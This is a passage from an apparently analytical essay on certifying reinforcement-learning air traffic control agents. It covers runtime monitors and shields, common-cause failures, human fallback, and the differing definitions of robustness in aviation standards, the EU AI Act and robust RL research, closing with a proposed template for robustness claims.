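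The monitor has to act early enough for the rule to work. Suppose two jets at the same altitude are flying head-on at 480 knots each, and the rule tells one to descend 1,000 feet. The crew takes 30 seconds to respond, and the descent takes another 40 seconds at 1,500 feet per minute. It must be complete by the time the jets are 5 miles apart, 19 seconds before they would meet. The monitor must therefore step in at least 89 seconds before they would meet, when they are 24 miles apart. At that distance, the policy may have been about to resolve the conflict with a turn. The descent could also lead to a conflict with a third aircraft, so a rule verified for two aircraft may not be safe in a busy sector.

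A cautious monitor will often intervene needlessly. Suppose the policy makes a decision every 12 seconds and fails once in 10,000 hours. If the monitor wrongly rejects one good decision in 1,000, it causes 0.3 needless interventions per hour, or 3,000 for every real failure. Monitoring the ODD can cause even more. A monitor based on the ODDs that researchers at DLR derived from recorded data would hand over control far too often, because those ODDs left out so many valid states.

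Sunberg, Kochenderfer and Pavone (2016), in *Optimized and Trusted Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, reverse the arrangement. A simple, trusted rule always controls the drone, and the optimised part only adjusts the rule's settings within a range engineers already trust. This makes the rule less overcautious without letting the optimiser choose actions freely. The method requires a trusted rule for the whole task, which air traffic control does not yet have.

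### When the monitor and the policy fail together

The attraction of a monitor is that failure rates multiply. If a policy fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour and the monitor misses one failure in 1,000, the combined rate is

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour

This holds only if the monitor's misses are unrelated to what made the policy fail. Let λ be the policy's failure rate, m the share of ordinary failures that the monitor misses, and β the share of failures whose cause defeats both. The combined rate is then

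λ × [β + (1 − β) × m]

| Share of policy failures that defeat both (β) | Combined failures per hour |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 in 100 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 in 10 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

If a tenth of failures defeat both, the combined failure rate is about 100 times higher than the figure obtained by simple multiplication. A better monitor would hardly help, because the combined rate would still be about 10⁻⁵ even if the monitor missed only one ordinary failure in a million.

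The policy and the monitor can fail for the same reason. If the radar picture freezes, both receive data in which aircraft appear to be safely apart. A wrong wind forecast can cause errors in both. If their designers used the same encounter model, neither has been exposed to the traffic that the model leaves out.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility*, argue that a reward that combines safety and efficiency hides which actions are dangerous. They train two networks, one to estimate safety and the other to estimate progress towards the destination. A monitor could read the safety estimate directly, which seems useful, but a position error that misleads the policy would also reach the monitor, so both could easily fail together.

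To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than one in 1,000 policy failures, developers need about 3,000 independent policy failures, all of which the monitor catches. If the policy fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, collecting that many takes 30 million hours of operation. Project Bluebird's digital twin can simulate a sector at 50 times real speed, so a thousand computers simulating one sector each at that speed would need 25 days. That is feasible, but the result would cover only the shared causes of policy and monitor failure that somebody had built into the simulator.

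### What a shield costs

A shield is a monitor that replaces an unsafe action before it takes effect. Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of a shield for an RL policy that controlled the throttle of a simulated F-16. The policy had to bring the aircraft to a commanded speed and hold it there, which is much simpler than separating traffic. The shield predicted the speed over the next 0.6 seconds, added a margin for prediction error, and chose a throttle setting that should meet the requirement even in the worst case within that margin.

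In the hardest test, the researchers changed the aircraft's aerodynamics, added noise and delay, and shifted the target speed partway through. The policy alone met the requirement in 12 of 20 runs. It met it in 15 with a simple shield that only limited how fast the throttle could move, and in 19 with the predictive shield. If the predictive shield made no difference, a gap as large as 12 versus 19 would arise only about 2% of the time. Still, its one failure in 20 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 22%.

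In ordinary conditions, all three versions met the requirement every time, so the shields slowed the aircraft's response without any benefit. The policy took 2.3 seconds to settle at a new speed without a shield, 4.7 seconds with the simple shield and 6.3 seconds with the predictive shield.

In air traffic control, the equivalent would be extra turns, level-offs and delays in normal traffic. This disruption may be acceptable, but it would probably be greater in a dense sector, where each unnecessary turn can lead to more instructions for the next pair of aircraft. The F-16 shield also searched over only one number, the throttle setting. A shield for 15 aircraft would have to consider combinations of instructions every few seconds, and Beirami and Islam warn that computing time may become significant in larger systems.

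### The controller as fallback

Many proposals leave the hardest cases to a human controller, who would watch the AI and take over if it failed. People are not well suited to this role. In experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a pointer for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They began to miss more of the jumps within the first half hour.

In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman found that an automated aid for detecting conflicts improved experienced controllers' performance while it worked. When it was unreliable, the controllers were worse at spotting a particular conflict than they were without any aid. A controller who can find 95% of conflicts unaided may therefore find less than 95% of those that an AI misses, so the safety calculation should not use the unaided figure.

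A human controller also needs time to take over. When one controller relieves another, the newcomer normally watches the traffic and gets a briefing first. Suppose a controller who has been supervising needs a minute to understand a developing conflict. In the example of the two head-on jets, the alarm must then sound 149 seconds before the jets would meet, when they are about 40 miles apart, instead of 89 seconds before. Predictions are less certain that far ahead, so there will be more false alarms, and controllers may start to ignore them.

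The alarm must also be hard to miss. The NTSB recommended making the FAA's existing conflict alerts more noticeable and varying them with the severity of the conflict. It made this recommendation for controllers who were handling the traffic themselves, so a supervisor with little to do would presumably need even more help noticing a conflict.

Clear rules about authority are just as important. Since the Überlingen collision, in which a crew received conflicting instructions, the rules have had to be unambiguous. Pilots must now follow a collision avoidance advisory over a controller's instruction, and a controller who learns that an aircraft is following an advisory must stop giving it separation instructions. An AI controller needs a similar rule for when a human takes over. If the human turns one aircraft while the policy is still instructing the other, both aircraft could be worse off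 than if the human or the policy had acted alone.

Controllers would get little practice at any of this. A controller who supervises a policy with a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour for 1,500 hours a year would see it fail about once every seven years. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation leaves people with the most difficult tasks while taking away the everyday work that kept them skilled.

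### Shadow operation and staged introduction

The usual reply is that autonomy can be introduced in stages. An AI controller can first run in shadow mode, as Project Bluebird planned for its agents. It can then advise, then handle a quiet sector at night, and take on more only if each stage goes well.

Collision avoidance provides some support for this approach. A limited introduction of TCAS revealed surveillance problems and led to changes in its alerts. TCAS also sends a message to the ground with every advisory, and the FAA collected data on more than 100,000 such encounters around 21 busy terminal areas. Over 80% of the alerts occurred in normal operations, which gave the ACAS X designers a clear target. EUROCONTROL's validation report also recommended monitoring ACAS Xa in service. But the lessons came mostly from alerts, which are common, and collisions remained far too rare to measure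 this way.

Shadow operation can test one part of the layered argument, the policy's failure rate. Supporting a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour takes about 30,000 hours without a failure, or roughly four months in ten sectors. This is practical if researchers can recognise a failure when the policy's instructions have no effect on the traffic. Showing that the monitor rarely fails along with the policy would take far longer, because it requires 3,000 policy failures and ten sectors would produce only about nine a year at that rate.

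Staged introduction has a similar limit. A year of operation on quiet nights reveals little about how the system would perform on a stormy afternoon, so each stage needs its own evidence. The human fallback may also weaken over time, because the controllers who supervise the first stages will have spent years separating traffic themselves, but their successors may not have. Employers could schedule regular manual shifts and simulator sessions with planted failures, although these would take some of the staff time that the automation was meant to save.

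## What robustness means in aviation, machine learning and law

At each stage of such an introduction, a supplier would have to convince an authority that the system is robust. Aviation software standards, EASA's AI guidance, international AI standards, the EU's AI Act and RL researchers all use the word, but they differ on what has to stay the same and under which disturbances.

A single wrong position report can show how these meanings differ. A northbound jet and a southbound jet are at the same altitude, 45 nautical miles apart, each flying at 480 knots. If nobody acts, the southbound jet will pass 0.05 miles to the right of the northbound one. An AI agent advises the controller to turn the northbound jet 20 degrees away from the side on which the other will pass. With perfect data, it advises a left turn. If a radar error of 0.1 miles makes the southbound jet appear set to pass 0.05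 miles to the left, the agent advises a right turn instead. Both turns are safe. If the pilot responds after 30 seconds, and treating the turn as instant, the jets pass about 6.5 miles apart after the left turn and 6.4 after the right turn, well over the 5-mile minimum.

### Conventional aviation software

In aviation software, robustness mainly concerns abnormal inputs. SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)*, from an online reference for systems engineers, gives a 2010 definition from three standards bodies: the degree to which a system works correctly despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions. DO-178C, the airborne counterpart of the ground standard DO-278A, uses the word similarly. Its robustness tests cover abnormal inputs and conditions, according to arc42, a website on software architecture. The contents list in the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) has separate headings for these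 tests and for tests over the normal range of inputs.

A robustness test of the conflict aid might feed it an altitude of minus 40,000 feet, a position report that arrives ten seconds late, or no report at all. The aid passes if it does what its requirements specify, such as rejecting the value and warning the controller. A radar error of 0.1 miles is normal, so it belongs in the normal range tests. A robustness test of this kind would never reveal the agent's switch from left to right.

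### EASA's two kinds of stability

EASA defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under all foreseeable conditions". For a learned component, it divides this into generalisation and robustness in adverse conditions. Adverse conditions include rare values and combinations within the ODD, inputs unlike the training data, and inputs designed to mislead the model.

EASA also asks for evidence of two kinds of stability. A learning algorithm is stable if small changes to the training data do not change the resulting model much. EASA mentions random initialisation as another possible source of instability, which applies directly to RL. A trained model is stable if small changes to its input cause only small changes to its output:

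‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

Here x and x′ are two inputs, f is the model, and δ and ε are the largest changes that count as small.

Whether the agent passes depends on what f outputs, even though the controller sees the same reversal either way. If f gives the change of heading, the two outputs are −20 and +20 degrees, which differ by 40 degrees, so the agent fails for any reasonable ε. If f gives a score for each turn, the scores might change only from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, and the agent passes with an ε of 0.05.

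An agent that sometimes advises left and sometimes right must have a boundary between the two, and inputs on opposite sides of it can be arbitrarily close together. No δ in the formula is therefore small enough to keep the advice unchanged everywhere, yet EASA wants applicants to verify stability across the whole ODD. EASA suggests that developers could search for misleading inputs, add them to the training data and retrain the model, but here retraining would only move the boundary.

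An agent that always advises a right turn has no boundary and satisfies the formula, but it is dangerous. If the southbound jet would have passed 2 miles to the right, a right turn takes the northbound jet across its path, and they pass only 4.5 miles apart. If the southbound jet is equally likely to pass anywhere from 5 miles to the left to 5 miles to the right, this agent loses separation in about 36% of encounters. Testing stability is therefore useful only alongside a measure of safety.

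### The ISO/IEC standards

The international bodies ISO and IEC publish the main general standards for AI. The draft third part of their 24029 series on neural networks (ISO/IEC, 2025) takes its terms from ISO/IEC 22989, the general AI vocabulary, and describes robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances". Read literally, that phrase would rule out every system, since no conflict aid can perform normally with every radar off.

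Even "performance" is ambiguous. As arc42 notes, software engineers usually use it to mean speed, whereas AI researchers use it to mean how well a system does its task. An engineer could therefore check that the agent still answers within a second and report that it has maintained its performance. ISO/IEC 25059, a related standard on AI system quality, avoids the ambiguity by using the term "functional correctness".

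The draft becomes more useful when it turns to testing. The tester has to state the intended conditions and the disturbance, and where the method needs it, what response is acceptable. The draft describes four properties that a tester can choose from:

- Stability: the output does not change.
- Sensitivity: the output may change, but only within set limits.
- Relevance: the inputs that most influence the output are ones that a person would accept as good reasons for it.
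- Reachability: over a sequence of decisions, the system does not bring about a particular set of states, such as losses of separation.

The agent fails the stability test. It would probably pass the relevance test, because the side on which the other aircraft will fly by is a good reason to choose a direction. It passes the reachability test if the controller acts on its first piece of advice, whichever turn that is.

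However, the radar error changes from one update to the next, and the agent's advice may change with it. Suppose updates arrive every six seconds, and each error is independent and equally likely to take any value up to 0.1 miles in either direction. Each update then has a 25% chance of producing a right turn. If the agent first advises left, there is a 76% chance that at least one of the next five updates reverses the advice before the pilot starts to turn. An aircraft that followed every reversal could fly almost straight on towards the other aircraft, even though each piece of advice would be safe on its own.

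ISO/IEC warns that statistical tests can miss some of the sequences that lead to an unsafe state, and that the probability of missing them is hard to assess. It recommends such tests only for systems whose output space is small enough to cover.

The draft also treats confident predictions as a sign of robustness, which seems wrong for this agent. A well-designed agent should have no strong preference between two equally good turns, and a badly trained one may be confident in a dangerous turn.

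### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the least specific about robustness. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, *Lost in Vagueness*, 2025). It leaves the measures and thresholds to standards and benchmarks. Nolte, Rateike and Finck, in *Robustness in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find that researchers have paid little attention to what the legal term means.

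Article 15 applies to air traffic control only through EASA's rules, and it would not settle whether the system in the example is robust. A supplier could argue that a system that keeps aircraft 6.4 miles apart has an appropriate level of robustness. An authority could reply that the system is not as resilient as possible if ordinary radar noise can reverse its advice.

The Act also treats deliberately misleading inputs differently from EASA's guidance. Article 15 covers them under cybersecurity, while EASA includes them in robustness. If an attacker had caused the 0.1-mile error, the reversal would be a cybersecurity problem under the Act and a robustness problem under EASA's guidance.

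### Robust reinforcement learning

RL researchers have a more exact meaning. Ordinary RL looks for the policy with the highest expected reward in one simulated world. Robust RL considers a set U of possible worlds, each with its own transition probabilities T, and looks for the policy that does best in the worst of them:

maximise over π: min over T in U of E[Σ γᵗ rₜ | π, T]

Suppose pilots respond after 10 seconds in 90% of encounters, after 30 seconds in 9% and after 60 seconds in 1%. In these three cases, policy A scores 100, 95 and 20 points, and policy B scores 85, 84 and 80 (all figures are invented). Policy A has the higher average (98.8 against 84.9) but the lower worst-case score (20 against 80), so robust RL chooses B. If the designer leaves the 60-second response out of U, robust RL chooses A. A supplier who describes a policy as robust in this sense therefore has to state what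 was in U.

U does not include the radar error, because that error affects what the agent observes, whereas T describes how the aircraft move. A policy trained for the worst winds and slowest pilots may therefore still react badly to a small position error. Other branches of robust RL deal with errors in observations and actions, but a policy protected against one type of error may still be vulnerable to another.

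*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 82,000 experiments on robot hands, drone swarms, road traffic signals and voltage control. Policies that coped with disturbed actions could fail under disturbed observations, and policies that coped with a small disturbance to every agent could fail under a larger one to a single agent. None of the tasks was air traffic control, but the findings are a good reason to test each type of disturbance separately.

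Li, Mao and colleagues score most disturbances by average reward instead of worst-case reward. For changes to the environment, such as an object's mass, they report the worst of 50 random runs. If 1% of possible environments cause a failure, 50 random runs will include none of them about 60% of the time. The worst result in a test is therefore often much better than the true worst case.

### Plans that survive disruption

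Operations staff use "robust" to describe plans. A flow manager would call an afternoon's plan robust if a thunderstorm could close one route without overloading any sector or forcing a new plan. Another SEBoK definition, resistance to external demands "without degradation or loss of functionality", fits this use better.

The agent may fail this test even though both turns are safe. Suppose the controller had planned for a third aircraft to descend east of the northbound jet's route. The right turn puts the jet in that aircraft's way, so the controller has to delay the descent and give more instructions. The assessor would want to know how often this happens and how much work it causes.

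| Use of the word | What has to hold | Result for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional software | The required response to abnormal inputs | Not tested, because the error is normal |
| EASA, general definition | Performance in all foreseeable conditions | Passes if performance means separation |
| EASA, stability of the trained model | Small changes in output | Fails on headings, may pass on scores |
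| ISO/IEC, stability | Unchanged output | Fails |
| ISO/IEC, reachability | No unsafe state | Passes if the first advice stands |
| AI Act, Article 15 | An appropriate level | Open to argument |
| Robust RL | The best worst case over a set of transition models | Not tested, because radar errors are not in the set |
| Operations | A plan that still works | Depends on the other traffic |

### How both sides can be right

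In a hypothetical test, the supplier simulates 10,000 of these encounters. The southbound jet is equally likely to pass anywhere within 5 miles on either side, and the radar has random errors of up to 0.1 miles. The agent chooses once in each encounter, and the pilot follows its advice. No encounter ends in a loss of separation, so the 95% upper limit on the probability of a loss is 3 in 10,000 per encounter. The supplier reports that the agent is robust to radar noise.

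The authority's assessor reruns the same encounters without the errors and finds that the advice differs in about 50 of them, or 0.5%. If the assessor allows changes in only 0.1% of encounters, the agent is not robust. An assessor who picks the most misleading error for each encounter, instead of a random one, finds about 200 changes. All these calculations are correct, but the two sides have measured different things.

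Both measures are reasonable. The supplier can point to the agent that always turns right, which would pass the assessor's test but lose separation in a third of encounters. The assessor can reply that the simulation assumed the southbound jet would fly straight. If another system turned that jet 20 degrees to its own right, a left turn by the northbound jet would take both of them west, still on a collision course. Systems can coordinate their turns only if the agent's advice is predictable, so consistent advice can be a safety requirement too.

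### Resilience, reliability and generalisation

Robustness can be confused with resilience, reliability and generalisation. Suppose a sector's radar picture freezes for one minute. Robustness, in the broad sense, is how well the agent keeps aircraft apart during that minute. Resilience is how well it returns to normal service afterwards. Reliability is the probability that it works without failure for a stated period, so it also depends on how often the radar freezes. Generalisation is how well it handles new traffic of the kind it was trained on, with the radar working.

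An agent can have a low overall failure rate and still have no robustness to a rare fault. For example, an agent might fail every time the radar freezes. If the radar freezes only once in 100,000 hours, the fault adds just 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, which might be acceptable for a planning tool.

Li, Mao and colleagues give separate formulas for robustness and resilience, which are roughly:

robustness = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], with disturbance u present throughout

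resilience = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], starting from the state that u has caused, with no further disturbance

Both scores are averages over the possible disturbances, but they can differ widely. In the case studies, some policies recovered well from an unusual starting position but failed under constant noise. The reverse was true of others, often because their training had included few unusual positions. An air traffic policy trained almost entirely on well-separated aircraft could also fail to recover from an unusual position.

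The documents draw different boundaries between robustness, resilience and related terms. EASA defines resilience as continuing to operate while an error or fault is present. This definition does not require recovery and is close to what a software engineer calls robustness. EASA also makes generalisation part of robustness, whereas Li, Mao and colleagues see resilience as a practical form of generalisation. ISO/IEC 25059 places robustness under reliability. A supplier who measures recovery time and reports it to EASA as "resilience" has therefore not measured what EASA means by the term.

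### Metrics from power grids

The AI4REALNET project, which studies AI for power grids, railways and air traffic, has turned these ideas into numbers for RL agents. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, tested an agent that reroutes electricity to prevent overloaded lines in a small simulated grid. They falsified its measurements without changing the grid itself and compared its behaviour with an undisturbed run. Their main measures of robustness were:

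- reward lost, Σ Rᵘ − Σ Rᵖ, where Rᵘ is the reward at each step without the disturbance and Rᵖ the reward with it
- the number of actions that changed, and how similar each new action was to the original
- the number of steps before the grid failed

They linked the ISO/IEC property of stability to changed actions, and reachability to time to failure. For resilience, they measured how long the reward kept falling after a disturbance, how long it took to recover, and the area between the disturbed and undisturbed reward curves.

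They used three kinds of disturbance. One imitated faults by deleting or distorting measurements at random. Another changed any measurement by up to 10% at every step to make the agent's best action look worse. The third was an attacker trained with reinforcement learning to choose what to falsify and when.

| Disturbance | Actions changed per 1,000 steps | Similarity of changed actions (1 = identical) | Falls in reward per 1,000 steps |
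|---|---|---|---|
| Random faults | 6 to 34 | 0.004 to 0.005 | 0.64 to 0.88 |
| Small errors at every step | 1.7 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Trained attacker | 53 | 0.025 | 0.38 |

The agent's total reward and time to failure mostly stayed above 90% of their normal values under random faults and small errors, but fell below 30% under the trained attacker. So the agent was robust to the first two disturbances, but an average over all three would have hidden how fragile it was to the attacker.

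The last column shows how a resilience measure can mislead. The trained attacker did by far the most damage but caused the fewest separate falls in reward, probably because the grid often failed early, which left little time for repeated falls and recoveries. Reports should therefore give recovery figures alongside the share of runs that survived long enough to recover.

These measures would need several changes for air traffic:

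- Reward lost should give way to losses of separation, NMACs and smallest distances, since a total reward can hide a safety problem.
- Time to failure ends when the grid collapses, but traffic continues after a loss of separation. Time spent below the minimum would be more informative.
- Changed actions should come from giving the agent true and false data about the same traffic. After one different turn, the traffic itself differs, and later changes in advice may have nothing to do with the false data.
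- Similarity should compare the resulting flight paths as well as the instructions, since a left and a right turn are opposites but may be equally safe.
- Disturbances should imitate radar faults. Tjhay and colleagues chose 10% because power companies' checks can miss errors of that size, but a 10% error in a distance of 45 miles is 4.5 miles, almost the whole separation minimum.

The recovery measure would need the biggest change for air traffic. The grid agent took about 390 to 530 steps on average to recover its reward, or 33 to 44 hours at five minutes a step. Two jets flying head-on from 5 miles apart collide in 19 seconds. A test for air traffic would have to measure recovery in seconds and count a collision as a failure to recover.

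The existing measures could suit flow planning better. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes planning tools that balance controllers' workload up to seven days ahead, so measuring recovery over several hours would be meaningful. The paper also finds that decisions in power, rail and air traffic have much in common, but that their consequences are largely specific to each sector. This supports borrowing the measures but not the thresholds, which Tjhay and colleagues leave to future work.

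### Attempts at a shared vocabulary

Several organisations have tried to standardise the terms used in the field. In December 2024 EUROCAE and SAE published a taxonomy of AI for aviation, numbered ER-027 by EUROCAE and AIR6987 by SAE. EUROCAE (2024) presented it as a common language for airborne and air traffic systems. The 25-page document classifies AI techniques but, according to SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024), contains no guidance, objectives or safety considerations. It can help a supplier and an authority agree on whether a system uses reinforcement learning, but not on whether the system is robust.

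HUCAN, the European certification project, produced a glossary for people in aviation and AI. According to SESAR JU, the EU's air traffic research partnership, it combines official definitions from the AI Act, EU data protection law and EASA's AI roadmap with ideas from ethics guidelines. It has sections on technology, regulation and society. Collecting the definitions in one place saves readers from searching several documents, but it does not reconcile the definitions with each other.

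The EU and the United States also have a joint list of AI terms, whose first edition defined 65. The second, the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, added 13 terms and amended 24, but neither robustness nor resilience was among them. Its revised entry for "trustworthy AI" requires systems to be robust "from a technical and social perspective", which broadens the word further. Because 24 of the original terms drew no comments, the drafters saw an emerging consensus on them, but a definition may also draw no comments because it is loose enough for everyone to accept.

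### The case against a single definition

Tamponi and colleagues argue that better wording will not make a general definition of robustness precise, because robustness is not a fixed property of a system. Anyone who uses the word has to specify "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". The answers depend on the use, the data and the model, so a general definition has to leave them open.

Their main example is a pair of studies that used similar neural networks to detect disease in medical images. One team, working on kidney cancer, tested its network against six kinds of image changes designed to mislead it. The other, working on tuberculosis, trained its network on X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. Both teams used the same measure to see how accuracy changed, but success on one test would be very weak evidence of success on the other.

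There is still a case for a general definition. The AI Act covers both recruitment software and power grids, so it needs a word that applies to both, and general standards are easier to write and maintain. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre wants a small number of general standards, with sector-specific additions only where strictly necessary, but it also wants them to be clear enough for practical use. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that one document can be that general and that specific. They propose general standards for principles and terms, separate standards for the risks in each field, and a regularly updated collection of tests and benchmarks.

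Tamponi and colleagues seem right that tests and thresholds should depend on the application. A 0.1-mile position error is irrelevant to a recruitment tool, and even within air traffic control it matters far more for a tool that helps controllers keep aircraft apart than for a forecast of tomorrow's demand. But this does not mean that every field needs its own way of stating a robustness claim.

### A common template

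A supplier and an authority could agree on the form of a robustness claim without agreeing on one definition. Each claim would state the disturbance, its size, the measure and the threshold. In the example, the disagreement then becomes easy to see:

| Question | Supplier | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Which disturbance? | Random radar position errors | The most misleading error in each encounter |
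| What size? | Up to 0.1 nautical miles | Up to 0.1 nautical miles |
| Which measure? | Share of encounters with a loss of separation | Share of encounters in which the advice changes |
| What threshold? | Below 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 1,000 |
| Result in 10,000 encounters | 0, so the agent passes | About 200, so it fails |

Tamponi and colleagues cite the philosophers Freiesleben and Grote, who describe robustness as a relation between a target, a modifier, a domain and a tolerance. Under the ISO/IEC draft, testers set and justify thresholds before the assessment, so a supplier cannot choose a pass mark after seeing the result.

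For air traffic, a robustness claim needs the four entries plus the range of traffic it covers, which the ODD can supply, and the duration of the disturbance. Duration matters because one wrong radar update has a very different effect from a minute of wrong updates. If the result comes from sampling, the claim also needs a confidence level.

The template would give every claim the same form, which would satisfy people who want a common language, and each field could still set its own values. It would only partly address the worry about arbitrary choices, because a supplier could fill in ten rows with mild disturbances and leave out the frozen radar. Aviation would therefore need a minimum list of disturbances that every applicant has to test, perhaps in guidance that accompanies ED-324. The seven parameters in the invented ODD for a conflict aid would be a reasonable start. ISO/IEC also calls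 for tests of meaningful combinations, and seven parameters make 21 pairs.

The system's safety assessment can supply a limit on losses of separation, but a limit on changed advice is harder to derive from it, because the harm depends on how controllers react and on which other systems rely on the advice. Experiments could help to set that limit by measuring how many reversals controllers tolerate before they start to ignore the agent or make more mistakes.
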